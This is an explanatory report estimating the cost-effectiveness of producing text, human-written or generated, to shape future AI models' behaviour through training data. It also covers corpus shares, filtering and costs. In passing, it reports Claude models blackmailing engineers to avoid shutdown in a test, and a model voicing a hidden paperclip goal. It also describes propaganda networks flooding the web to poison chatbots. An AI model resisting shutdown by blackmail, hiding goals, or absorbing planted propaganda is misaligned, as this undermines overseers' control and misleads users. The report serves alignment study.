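# Cost-effectiveness of writing for future AI compared with other alignment work

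## What is being compared, and how to measure it

Writing for AI means producing text partly or wholly so that future AI models will train on it. Some essayists, bloggers and small nonprofit groups do it in the hope that the models will behave better. This makes it a form of alignment work, the effort to get AI systems to act as people want. It competes for money and time with other alignment work in technical research, direct dealings with AI companies, and government policy. Its cost-effectiveness depends on how the text affects a model and on what the same money would have achieved elsewhere.

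### How text reaches a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, process text in tokens. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a 3,000-word essay is roughly 4,000 tokens. A model's corpus is all the text its developer trains it on.

Training has three stages. In pretraining, the first and longest, the model learns to predict how documents in a very large corpus continue. Midtraining is a shorter stage that uses selected, higher-quality text. The term is loose, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between the other two, typically smaller than pretraining and larger than post-training. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, add that developers use this phase to improve data quality and to increase the length of text a model can handle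 at once. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant through example conversations and reinforcement learning, which makes responses the developer prefers more likely and others less likely.

The stages differ greatly in size. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained the small research models in *Alignment Pretraining* on 500 billion tokens of pretraining data, 50 billion of midtraining data and about 4 billion of example conversations. Commercial corpora run to trillions of tokens. The dose of one kind of text is the amount of it in a corpus, measured as a count of tokens or as a share. The same story makes up a ten times larger share of their midtraining data than of their pretraining data.

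A corpus can shape a model's conduct as well as supply it with facts, because a speaker's character helps predict what they will write next. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses the word persona for the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining gives a model many personas and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Because the Assistant is an AI, its character comes partly from the AIs in the corpus. In one of their examples, they began a Claude model's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, and the model supplied the goal of making paperclips. They think it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal, which is a stock motive in stories of AI takeover.

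The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis extends this account to everything people have written about dangerous AI. It holds that a model trained on novels in which machines turn on their makers, and on technical papers that forecast deceptive AIs, learns to predict such behaviour from AIs and acts somewhat more that way in the role of an AI assistant. If so, text in which AIs behave well should have the opposite effect. Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a pretrained model draws on when it takes up a given persona. Their experiments shifted this prior in both directions.

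People still argue about how much the hypothesis explains. Alexander Turner, the Google DeepMind researcher whose essay helped prompt those experiments, told Transformer, for *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that it was still "pretty hypothetical". *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* (2026), a forum post whose title refers to stories that help make themselves true, disputes Anthropic's explanation of a test in which Claude models blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. The critic grants that models pick up behaviour from characters in the corpus, but sees no proof that stories about evil AI were to blame, since stories about human blackmailers would explain the result equally well. This objection matters little for a cost estimate, which depends on whether added text improves conduct, whatever made the conduct bad. The critic's more serious objection is that a superhuman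 AI with the wrong goals would work out that power is useful without any story to suggest it. If that is right, good stories improve weaker systems but do little about the most dangerous ones.

### What counts as writing for AI

"Writing for future AI" covers three activities with very different economics. The most familiar is publishing essays on the open web, where AI companies collect them along with other text. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern recommends this in *You Should Write More Online*.

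Other people have models do the writing. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Aaron Silverbook proposed offsetting the many stories about treacherous machines with many friendly ones, and he then published 5,000 AI-generated novels. Many retell old plots. *Silicon Morality Plays*, the progress report, mentions a *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion who stays helpful to the end. These novels are synthetic documents, which are texts that a model generates to resemble ordinary articles or fiction and that developers can train on.

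The third activity is preparing a dataset and offering it directly to AI companies. Two groups, Compassion in Machine Learning (CaML) and Sentient Futures, run a website that turns a visitor's prompt into an essay or story about AIs that protect animals and digital minds. According to their appeal, *Make the future non-human beings deserve*, they are assembling the results into packets of midtraining data for AI labs.

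An essay and a generated web corpus both take the open-web route, in which the author publishes the text and relies on AI companies to collect it. CaML's packets take the supplied-dataset route. The route matters more to the estimate than whether a person or a machine wrote the text, because it changes the chance that the text enters training, the stage at which it enters and the dose. Text can also switch routes. Silverbook's team supplied stories for some of the midtraining experiments of Tice and colleagues, and he reports in *Special Persona Training* that Geodesic, the research group behind those experiments, later tested another 40,000 of his stories. That is still some way short of success, because a research group's test model has no public users, and the text counts only when it helps a developer improve a model that people rely on.

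Writers' aims differ as well. In Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*, the blogger Scott Alexander distinguishes passing on what one knows, arguing for one's beliefs so that AIs come to share them, and giving AIs enough material to recreate the author later. The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* recounts the economist Tyler Cowen's reasons, which include versions of all three. Only arguing for values is an alignment intervention, and this includes stories that show an AI behaving well, because they promote a value by example. A post that teaches a model some economics makes the model more useful, and a diary that lets a model imitate its author may please the author, but neither gives much reason to expect the model to behave better. Alexander admits to a half-formed hope that an AI able to model him would drift towards his values, and any such effect should be counted with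 arguing for values.

He is also sceptical about writing arguments. Suppose someone writes a good essay for atheism. AI companies will probably train their models to stay neutral on religion whatever the corpus contains. If they don't, one essay will barely affect a model that averages over all its training text, and a model clever enough to think the question through won't need the essay. I think this objection is stronger against arguments than against examples.

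On the persona account, a story about an AI only has to shift the model's expectation of how an AI behaves, not persuade it as an argument would. The drowning problem applies to both stories and arguments.

### The alternatives

Technical research develops and tests methods for making AI systems behave as intended and for detecting when they don't. Lab engagement means persuading AI companies to adopt safer practices and helping them do it. Policy work seeks laws, standards and agreements that govern how companies build and use AI.

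These categories overlap. The experiments on whether good stories improve a model are themselves technical research, and supplying a dataset is partly lab engagement, because somebody has to get a company to take it. CaML's funding page, Manifund's *Compassion in Machine Learning*, reports that lab employees are very busy and need something very easy to incorporate. The cost of the dataset should include the hours spent meeting those employees and fitting the data to their needs. An estimate that omits those hours will understate the cost of writing.

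For anyone with a fixed budget, the project by CaML and Sentient Futures is a substitute for technical or policy work, because money spent on one can't be spent on the other. CaML and Sentient Futures say that it is no substitute, which is fair as a description of what each kind of work does.

### The estimate as a product

The value of a piece of writing for AI, per dollar, is a chain of multiplications divided by a cost:

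value per dollar = (P × E × S × U × V) ÷ C

- P is the chance that the text enters the training of a model people will use.
- E is its effect at the dose it has there, in percentage points off the misalignment rate. That rate is the share of test cases in which a model picks or takes the harmful or disloyal action.
- S is the share of the effect that survives later training.
- U is the share that would not have happened anyway.
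- V is the value of a one-point improvement.
- C is the cost, in dollars for a funder and usually in hours for a writer.

As an invented example, suppose a group spends $10,000 on a set of stories. There is a 50% chance that a company uses them (P = 0.5). If it does, they would lower the misalignment rate by two points (E = 2), half of that reduction would survive (S = 0.5), and a fifth of it would not have happened otherwise (U = 0.2). The expected gain is 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 points, or 0.01 points per $1,000. If several companies might use the same text, the total is the sum of the expected gains calculated for each.

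Because the terms multiply, one very small term makes the whole estimate small, however good the others look. Errors multiply too, so if P, E, S and U could each be three times too high, the product could be 81 times too high. The terms are also not independent. A company that accepts a dataset can also choose a late stage and a large dose for it, so a high P on the supplied-dataset route tends to come with a high E.

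S needs its own term because the findings on it conflict. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that the advantage of its synthetic documents disappeared after later tuning on 5,000 unrelated samples, while Tice and colleagues found that the effect weakened but lasted through post-training.

U measures the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happens with the work and what would have happened without it. Suppose a donated dataset of stories lowers a model's misalignment rate from 20% to 18%. Without it, the company training the model would have generated its own stories and reached 18.4%. The dataset's counterfactual effect is therefore 0.4 percentage points, a fifth of the total reduction. The example is plausible, since *Teaching Claude why* describes how Anthropic already trains Claude on fictional stories about admirable AIs and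 on documents about its constitution, the text that sets out Claude's intended character.

The estimate must also measure marginal value, which is what the next dollar or hour adds, rather than the average over everything spent so far. If the first 10,000 stories cut a misalignment rate from 20% to 10% and the next 10,000 cut it from 10% to 9%, the average is 5.5 points per 10,000 stories. But a funder considering a third batch should expect at most one point, unless the new stories differ in kind. The next dollar or hour adds more in a field where little has been done, and Shallow Review's *Hyperstition studies* estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers work on how stories enter training data and affect model behaviour. However, synthetic documents that AI companies produce themselves use up the early gains as much as documents from outsiders do.

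### Why a break-even comparison is safer

Nobody can estimate V with any confidence. Tice and colleagues measured misalignment rates by asking a small model to choose between two written courses of action. Turning those rates into an absolute figure, such as the reduction in the risk of catastrophe per dollar, requires a conversion rate between points on such a test and the behaviour of far more capable systems in the world. No one has measured that rate, and if a guess at it is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the final figure will be wrong by the same factor.

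A break-even comparison avoids most of this. The break-even probability is the chance of success at which writing matches an alternative per dollar. Suppose a $200,000 research grant has a one-in-ten chance of producing a method that lowers the misalignment rate by ten points, after allowing for what would have happened anyway. Its expected gain is one point, or 0.005 points per $1,000. The $10,000 set of stories yields 0.2 points if a company uses it (2 × 0.5 × 0.2), so it matches the grant when the chance of use is 25%. V cancels because both options produce the same kind of point. The comparison then depends on whether a company is more or less than 25% likely to use the stories, which people who know the companies can sensibly debate.

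Governments also use break-even thresholds when benefits are hard to price. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* has a chapter on switching values, the values of an uncertain input at which the preferred option changes. The White House budget office strongly recommends that agencies provide break-even figures, according to *Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis*, a law-review reply to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A threshold is useful only to someone who can judge whether the true value is above or below it, and Sunstein suggests using better-known values as bounds. For example, the value of a statistical life, then about $9 million, might cap the benefit of preventing a harm short of death. For writing for AI, the effect found in an experiment with a far larger dose of text than any one writer could supply can serve as a similar rough ceiling.

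Policy work fits the method least well. A law does not take points off a misalignment rate, so comparing it with a set of stories requires V again, because someone has to judge how many points the law is worth. That judgement is still only about the relative worth of two improvements, and an error in it matters less than an error about the absolute risk of catastrophe.

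## Working out what the text costs

The cost term in the formula, C, includes the cost of producing the words, which is easy to estimate because AI companies publish their prices and writers can count their hours. A million tokens cost about a dollar from a cheap model and often more than $100,000 from a human essayist. But many projects spend far more on other things, so an estimate of C that uses the token price alone can be more than ten times too low.

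### Paying people to write

The cost of an essay is what the writer could have earned in the time it took. If a 3,000-word essay takes ten hours and the writer could earn $50 an hour elsewhere, it costs $500. The essay is about 4,000 tokens long, so a million tokens at the same rate would cost $125,000 and take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The cost depends heavily on the writer. A million tokens would cost $25,000 if written by someone who needs four hours per essay and could earn $25 an hour, but $750,000 if written by an engineer who needs twenty hours and could earn $150 an hour.

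These sums assume that the writer wrote the text for AI. Many people who hope to influence models would write for human readers anyway, so their only cost is the extra work, such as posting a free copy outside a paywall. Half an hour of that work at $50 an hour costs $25, or $6,250 per million tokens. That is still hundreds of times the price of generated text.

A funder can also buy human input through a contest. CaML and Sentient Futures offer $5,000 in prizes for the best pieces from their website. Visitors supply only a prompt, which takes about thirty seconds, so the prize mostly buys human ideas. The organisers want people to write the prompts because this makes the stories more varied. If the prize drew 1,000 pieces of 2,000 tokens each, the text would cost $2,500 per million tokens.

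The same $5,000, offered as prizes for finished human essays, might bring in 1,000 of them at $1,250 per million tokens, but only because the losers work unpaid. If each entrant spent ten hours, their time would be worth $500,000 in total at $50 an hour, and the funder would be paying for 1% of it.

### Silverbook's novels and stories

Aaron Silverbook received $5,000 from Scott Alexander's grants programme for about five thousand novels, according to the announcement quoted in *Here's an Idea for You* (2025). His project, Hyperstition AI, grew out of a joke by Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They had ended a sceptical post about the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis by saying that, if it were true, a few thousand books about well-behaved AIs would solve alignment. Silverbook and a cofounder were already building a publishing house for AI-written fiction.

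In his proposal, Silverbook put the cost of generating a 100,000-word book at "a few dollars". At $3 a book, that is $22.50 per million tokens. He also guessed that $7,000 would double the amount of friendly-AI fiction on the internet, which he took to be about 300 million words. That is $17.50 per million tokens. The grant implied a lower price of a dollar a novel, or $7.50 per million tokens if the novels ran to full length. He hoped the project would eventually support itself, with readers paying two dollars each for their own computing.

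Silverbook delivered the 5,000 novels and then, for the experiment with Geodesic, 40,000 short stories of about 10,000 words each. The stories alone come to roughly half a billion tokens. In his final spending report, he called the $5,000 grant "a useful drop in the bucket" towards the cost of generating about a billion tokens. Dividing the grant by the output gives $5 per million tokens, but the actual price was higher because the grant paid for only a small part of the work. At the proposal's rate of $17.50 per million, a billion tokens would have cost $17,500. If the grant covered a tenth of the cost, the price was $50 per million.

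These prices exclude the work of deciding what the model should write. Aaron Silverbook wanted existing plots because models tend to end stories at the wrong point. Blog readers sent him about two hundred suggestions, but most lacked the beat-by-beat structure that the models needed. He then asked chatbots to summarise popular fiction in the public domain, which produced about 2,000 usable outlines, though the chatbots often made mistakes. He took the other 3,000 from WikiPlots, a collection of plot summaries. Each prompt also included three random story conventions and several pages of writing advice.

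The short stories needed a new design, with lists of settings, literary forms and roles for the benevolent beings at their centre. Each story had to illustrate three principles from Anthropic's constitution, and some were hard to illustrate. *Special Persona Training* explains that the obvious villain for a story against racism is a very racist man, and that the models tended to avoid writing one. If all this work took 350 hours at $50 an hour, it cost $17,500, as much as generating a billion tokens at the proposal's price.

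Some of that literary effort may be wasted on a model. Silverbook suspects that his stories are too repetitive for people to enjoy and not repetitive enough for ideal training, and blunt repeated statements did slightly better than fiction in Geodesic's first test. Hyperstition nevertheless went on to pay for better prose. *Machining Friction*, a newsletter essay, quotes a message in which the organisers of Hyperstition's "Unslop" contest promised a paid Claude subscription to each entrant who had survived two rounds of cuts. Such spending makes sense if the aim is fiction that people will read, but justifying it as a way to train models would require evidence that better prose has a larger effect.

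### CaML's documents and salaries

In its first published budget, CaML requested $159,000 for one year. Of this, $140,000 was for three full-time staff and $9,000 was for a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives donations on the group's behalf. The remaining $10,000 or so was for computing, to generate 1.2 million synthetic documents with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model at less than a cent per document.

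The price per token depends on the length of a document. The dataset that Brazilek and Tidmarsh used in their experiments for CaML contained 3 million tokens of text about compassion in about 3,000 documents, or 1,000 tokens each. At that length, $10,000 buys 1.2 billion tokens, at about $8 per million. Their model was trained on 5.12 million tokens, which would mean about 1,700 tokens per document and two billion tokens for $10,000, or roughly $5 per million. But the training ran for up to two passes, so the 5.12 million probably counts many tokens twice.

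The budget looks generous at list prices. Google charges $2.50 per million tokens of output from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and half that for batch jobs, so 1.2 billion tokens would cost $3,000, or $1,500 in batches. The remaining $7,000 or more could cover prompts and rejected drafts, although CaML warned that filtering and better models could raise the cost.

Staff cost far more than generation. Dividing the full $159,000 budget by 1.2 billion tokens gives about $133 per million tokens, sixteen times the cost of generation alone. This somewhat overstates the documents' cost because it includes all the staff's work, such as building tests of how models treat animals. But the salaries were low, averaging under $47,000. A more ambitious version of the budget came to $349,800. It raised the three staff members' combined pay to $220,000 and added an engineer at $100,000, while keeping generation at $10,000.

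A later request from CaML was similar. It asked for $57,000 to fund two people for several more months, though the listed items add up to $59,000. Of the listed total, $48,000 was for pay, $4,000 for computing, and the rest for a conference and unexpected expenses. The money was meant to fund papers and published code rather than a large corpus.

That request also lists $69,000 from earlier supporters. Longview Philanthropy (with Macroscopic Ventures), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and an anonymous donor gave $20,000 each, and two individuals gave the rest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also agreed to match up to $63,000 of donations until June 2026. A matched dollar still counts as a cost, because the fund could have spent it on something else.

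The 1.2 million documents were only planned. The 3 million tokens in the dataset described by Brazilek and Tidmarsh would cost $7.50 to generate at Gemini 2.5 Flash's list price, and they used a lighter model. Generating a set of 2,500 documents took about two hours. Most of the work went into testing the documents' effects and writing the template, which included hand-made lists of 50 institutions and 40 subject areas. They also compared three generator models using identical templates, with only one training run per generator. Documents from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite raised the compassion score noticeably more than documents from the other two. A team that picks its generator by price alone may therefore get a weaker dataset, though comparing generators also costs money.

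### What generation costs now

Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists late-2026 prices per million output tokens of $15 for Gemini 4 Neon, one of Google's strongest models, and $7.50 for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The light models cost $2.50 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and $1.50 for 3.1 Flash-Lite. Batch jobs halve all four prices. A billion tokens therefore cost between $750, from 3.1 Flash-Lite in batch, and $15,000, from Neon at the standard price.

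A usable token costs more than a generated one. Google bills the reasoning that a model produces before its answer as output, so a 1,000-token story that takes 2,000 tokens of reasoning costs three times the list price. If the team throws away half the stories, each one kept costs six times the list price. The cheapest batch rate of $0.75 becomes $4.50 per million usable tokens, and the $1.50 rate becomes $9. CaML's $8 lies between them and is a reasonable default for short documents from a light model.

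Filtering doesn't have to be expensive. The website run by CaML and Sentient Futures scores each piece automatically by measuring how strongly it activates patterns associated with compassion inside a small open model. This saves people from reading everything, but someone still has to check that high-scoring texts improve a model.

### Testing the text and getting a company to use it

The most convincing test is to train a model from scratch with the text included and compare it with a model trained without it. Each run took Tice and colleagues about 20,000 hours on H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI training. In mid-October 2026, an hour on an H100 cost $2.74 in an index of actual transactions and $3.53 in advertised offers, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). One run would therefore cost about $55,000 to $71,000. SemiAnalysis'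 *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price on one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025, or $34,000 a run, to $2.35 an hour by March 2026.

The text for these experiments was cheap compared with the training runs. Tice and colleagues generated 14.9 million documents, about 11 billion tokens, using several free-to-download models along with GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. About half the documents showed AIs behaving well. At $1.50 per million tokens, that half would cost around $8,000, roughly a seventh of the lowest estimate for a single training run at October 2026 prices. The team reused an existing model as its baseline, and training the other three main variants would cost between $164,000 and $212,000 in total at those prices.

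Smaller tests cost much less. If cost is proportional to tokens, repeating only the midtraining stage, an eleventh of each run, would take about 1,800 chip-hours and cost $5,000 to $6,400. Brazilek and Tidmarsh ran an even smaller test, adjusting an existing model with a few thousand documents on donated chips. Small tests are good for choosing between versions of a dataset, but they give a company weaker evidence about what will happen after its own, much longer training.

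The supplied-dataset route also costs the company money. Its staff must check the documents for errors and legal problems, remove duplicates, run a trial and look for damage to the model's other abilities. If this takes two engineers four weeks, and each costs the company $500,000 a year, the total is about $77,000, several times what CaML budgeted for generating the text.

Training on the extra tokens also takes computing power. Based on figures from Tice and colleagues, training their model of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a billion tokens took about 36 chip-hours, or $100 to $130. Computing rises roughly in proportion to parameters, so training a model a hundred times larger on the same number of tokens would cost $10,000 to $13,000.

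A donor doesn't pay the company's costs, but those costs make the company less likely to accept the dataset. The donor's estimate should therefore include them only in P, the chance that the text enters training, because adding them to C as well would count them twice. Someone asking whether the project is worthwhile for everyone involved should add them to C, and let P reflect only the other reasons a company might refuse.

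### Which cost dominates

The table compares these projects. The essay and contest rows use the assumptions above. The last row prices the text at $1.50 per million tokens and excludes the researchers' pay.

| Form of writing | Project cost | Tokens | Cost per million tokens | Largest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 3,000-word essay | $500 | 4,000 | $125,000 | Writer's time |
| Contest for prompts | $5,000 | 2 million | $2,500 | Prize money |
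| Silverbook's proposal | $7,000 | 400 million | $17.50 | Generation |
| Silverbook's finished corpora | Over $5,000 | About 1 billion | Over $5 | Generation or design time |
| CaML's documents, generation only | $10,000 | 1.2 billion | $8 | Generation |
| CaML's whole first budget | $159,000 | 1.2 billion | $133 | Salaries |
| Tice and colleagues' stories of good AIs, with one full test | $63,000 to $79,000 | 5.5 billion | $11 to $14 | Testing |

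The last two columns matter for different decisions. Cost per million tokens helps a team choose how to produce a given amount of text, and by that measure a person is far more expensive than a model. It is a poor guide to value, because even a billion cheap tokens are worth nothing if no company uses them. For value per dollar, C should be the cost of the whole project, including design and testing.

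Cheaper models will therefore help some projects much more than others. When token prices fall, the costs of a volunteer who publishes whatever the model writes fall by almost as much. A staffed nonprofit saves little. If generation cost a tenth as much, CaML's first budget would shrink by about 6%.

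## Estimating how much one writer's text weighs in a corpus

A text's effect on a model, E in the formula, depends on the text's share of the corpus. One essay makes up about one part in ten billion, though this figure can overstate or understate the essay's effect.

### One essay in the whole corpus

The leading American companies don't publish the size of their corpora, but several other developers do. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained on 33 trillion tokens. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports 28.5 trillion for GLM-5, another Chinese model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes six fully open models from a university in Abu Dhabi, reports 22 trillion for four of them, and *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion.

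A 3,000-word essay has 4,000 tokens, which is 1.2 parts in ten billion of DeepSeek's corpus and 3.2 parts in ten billion of Motif 3's smaller one. A blogger who publishes such an essay every week for twenty years produces 4.2 million tokens, which is still only about one part in eight million of DeepSeek's corpus.

Tice and colleagues sharply lowered a small model's misalignment rate in experiments that used a dose of about 1%. In a corpus of 33 trillion tokens, that is 330 billion tokens, or 82.5 million essays. At $500 each, the essays would cost $41 billion. Generated text would cost $2.6 million at $8 per million tokens. Tice and colleagues paid much less, about $500 for roughly a billion tokens at batch prices, and at that rate the total would be $165,000. A large foundation could afford either price for generated text, but it would have trouble getting that much text into the corpus.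 Silverbook's finished corpora total about a billion tokens, or 1/330 of that amount.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, also estimates that language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 each year, which would cut an essay's share by almost three quarters. Recent growth looks slower, since GLM-5's corpus was only 24% larger than its predecessor's. An essay that stays online can enter the corpora of later models, so it may reach more models even as its share of each corpus shrinks.

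### Narrower denominators

Text added at a late training stage should be measured against the tokens in that stage, not the whole corpus. Midtraining for the K2-Horizon flagship used about 1.9 trillion tokens. One essay would be two parts in a billion of that, and 1% would be 19 billion tokens, which would cost $152,000. Tice and colleagues needed far less text because their midtraining stage was only 50 billion tokens long. They added 500 million tokens late in training, which would cost $4,000 at the same price, and got most of the benefit of adding text throughout.

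Nobody knows whether a fixed quantity of text is enough for a commercial model or whether the quantity has to grow with the corpus. Tice and colleagues list this as an open question. If 500 million tokens are enough at any scale, a small charity can pay for them. If the text has to make up a fixed share of the corpus, K2-Horizon's midtraining would need 38 times as many.

There is also a case for counting only text on the same subject, because pages about cooking have little bearing on how an AI in a story responds to being switched off. Silverbook's proposal relied on this idea. He guessed that a training set holds about a trillion words, of which at most 10 billion are science fiction and perhaps 1 billion are about AI. He thought the AI misbehaves in about 70% of that last group, which gives 700 million hostile words and 300 million friendly ones.

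Silverbook guesses that fiction about AI makes up 0.1% of a corpus. The filter that Tice and colleagues built to remove text about AI flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data, 93 times as much. Most of the gap arises because Silverbook counted stories, while the filter removed any document containing one of 151 general terms such as "LLM" or "transformer", or the name of an AI company, an AI safety organisation or a fictional villain such as Skynet. It also removed any document that contained both a word for an intelligent machine and a word from one of several lists of bad signs, such as "robot" and "dangerous". The lists include "goals", so the filter would remove a report on the goals scored at a robot football tournament.

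The researchers accepted many false alarms so that their filter would miss almost nothing. They tuned it to catch all 230 examples of hostile AIs and similar beings in a set of documents they had labelled, while flagging less than 10% of the training data. The 9.3% is therefore just under a limit they had set in advance, and it is better read as an upper bound on the share of text about AI than as a measurement of it. For example, the filter flagged a podcast transcript that is largely an advertisement for a networking course. Silverbook's 0.1% is not a measurement either, and it omits news, essays and technical papers, all of which could affect what a model learns about how AIs behave. The true share of relevant text probably lies somewhere in the wide range between the two figures.

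| Text in the denominator | Size in tokens | One essay, parts per billion | Tokens for 1% | Cost at $8 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's whole corpus | 33 trillion | 0.12 | 330 billion | $2.6 million |
| AI-related text, if 9.3% of that corpus | 3.1 trillion | 1.3 | 31 billion | $246,000 |
| K2-Horizon's midtraining | 1.9 trillion | 2.1 | 19 billion | $152,000 |
| Midtraining by Tice and colleagues | 50 billion | 80 | 500 million | $4,000 |
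| Fiction about AI, if 0.1% of DeepSeek's corpus | 33 billion | 121 | 330 million | $2,600 |

The share in the most favorable row does not imply the effect that Tice and colleagues measured. Their 5 billion tokens of good examples were 1% of the pretraining corpus but about 11% of the text that their filter flagged. If AI-related text also makes up 9.3% of DeepSeek's corpus, then matching that 11% takes 330 billion tokens, the same as before. Counting only AI-related text lowers the estimated cost only if such text makes up a smaller share of commercial corpora than of the experimental one.

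Larger corpora may well contain proportionally less AI fiction, because companies enlarge them with code, mathematics and text from their own models, which doesn't lead people to write more science fiction. If Silverbook's billion words of AI fiction stay fixed as corpora grow, his team's billion tokens, or 750 million words, would raise the friendly part from 300 million words to 1.05 billion and cut the hostile share from 70% to 40%, provided a company collected every word. If the amount of AI fiction instead grows in proportion to the corpus, a 33-trillion-token corpus holds about 10 billion tokens of friendly AI fiction. Doubling that at the price in his proposal would cost about $173,000, rather than the $7,000 he had hoped for.

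### Filters and duplicates

Companies discard most of the text they collect. Epoch AI estimates that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, holds hundreds of trillions of words before filtering, while the largest training sets use tens of trillions. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on another fully open model, starts with 252.6 billion web documents and removes those with common spam phrases or heavy internal repetition. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) goes further and keeps only the documents that its filtering models class as high-quality. In *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a project to collect the Portuguese web, scoring for quality and removing duplicates cut 176 billion tokens to 41 billion.

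The corpus sizes above are measured after such filtering, so an essay's share calculated from them assumes that the essay passes the filter. The chance of passing belongs in P, and an estimate that also lowers E for it will count the filter twice. A carefully written essay should be more likely to pass than the average page. Mass-produced stories may be less likely to, because DeepSeek removes "batched auto-generated and templated content" from its web data for fear that training on it will degrade the model.

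The companies don't object to machine-written text as such. About 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pretraining data are synthetic, roughly 10,000 times the output of Silverbook's team. But the K2 developers generated that text themselves, for purposes they chose. A filter on web data may treat an outside group's large generated corpus as spam, so the group has good reason to offer it to companies directly.

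Posting the same essay on ten websites adds little. The JoyAI team groups documents that share most of their wording and keeps one from each group. Stories that follow the same outline in different words would probably all be kept, but documents that fill in a template with new names might not be. But being copied by other people can help. The Olmo 3 team treats a high number of duplicates as a weak sign of quality, and after removing the copies it repeats the best text. It limits the repetition because the returns fall quickly after a handful of repeats.

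Favoured sources gain far more weight than this. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) uses a high-quality mixture of 50 billion tokens, 7% of which is Wikipedia. Those 3.5 billion tokens would be 0.01% of DeepSeek's corpus if they appeared there once, so they weigh 660 times as much in the smaller mixture. Wikipedia doesn't accept original arguments, but it summarises published ones, so a writer's arguments can reach it indirectly. A page in a public dataset can also enter the training of many models. Tice and colleagues took most of their training data from DCLM, a public collection of filtered web pages, and DCLM also supplied much of that 50-billion-token mixture.

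### Access and repetition

Some text never reaches the filters. A website's robots.txt file lists which parts of the site crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, may visit, and a sitemap lists pages for them to fetch. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run JavaScript, so it saves an empty page from the many modern sites that use JavaScript to load their articles. A post on Reddit mainly reaches the companies that pay for access. Silverbook put his 5,000 novels on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, as a single zip file. A developer can choose to download it, but a crawler will probably skip it. Licences matter most to developers who publish their data, such as the K2 team, because they need the right to redistribute it. A writer can deal with all of this in an afternoon by allowing crawlers, publishing plain pages outside any paywall and attaching a permissive licence.

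Repetition also affects whether a model learns a fact. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) trained small models on the same material until they had memorised all of it. A set of 60 million tokens got about 655 passes, or 39.3 billion tokens of training, while larger sets got about 100 passes. These figures overstate the minimum number of passes needed, since the goal was complete recall, but they suggest that a claim found in only one essay will have little effect on a model. The same claim has a better chance of being learned if dozens of writers restate it. For some narrow behaviours, the number of documents a model sees matters more than their share of the corpus.

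### Propaganda as a test case

Propagandists have tried to influence chatbots with more text than any essayist could write. The Pravda network is a group of websites that use AI tools to mass-produce pro-Kremlin propaganda. The American Sunlight Project counted 182 domains and about 3.6 million articles a year, according to Sadeghi, who led an early audit of the network's influence on chatbots. If an article averages 1,000 tokens, the network produces 3.6 billion tokens a year, more than three times the total output of Silverbook's team. The American Sunlight Project calls mass-producing text to influence chatbots "LLM grooming" and warns of it in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

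Little of this material had reached Common Crawl until recently. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, found only 37 pages from the network's English site in the archive in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. At 1,000 tokens each, those 40,000 pages would make up roughly one part in a million of DeepSeek's corpus if they all survived filtering. DFRLab expects that they will "almost certainly" skew future models, but it could not test this because the training data for the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles appeared.

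DFRLab could test older propaganda by giving the model the first sentence of an article and checking whether it produced the rest. The model reproduced one 2023 article almost word for word. The article, from the Russian state broadcaster RT, was about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times. Common Crawl had also archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the model reproduced none of them. Most articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, loaded through JavaScript, so the archive held the pages without their text. Press releases on the same sites were plain text, and the model could recite some of them, including the phone numbers.

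By this measure, seventeen copies of one article had more effect on the model than 10,000 pages did. But word-for-word recall depends heavily on repetition, and a model could pick up a site's slant without being able to quote it. Meta may also have filtered out the Doppelgänger site. Still, the result is some evidence that volume alone isn't enough to get a message into a model.

Audits have produced conflicting figures for how often chatbots repeat the Pravda network's claims. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots and found that they did so in about a third of answers. The peer-reviewed study *LLMs grooming or data voids?* put 13 questions to four chatbots, several times each, from Manchester and Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, and only four of those used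 the site to back the claim. The study criticises NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Its own sample is small and covers one day, but it explains its method, and its low figure is the better guide to what an ordinary user would have seen.

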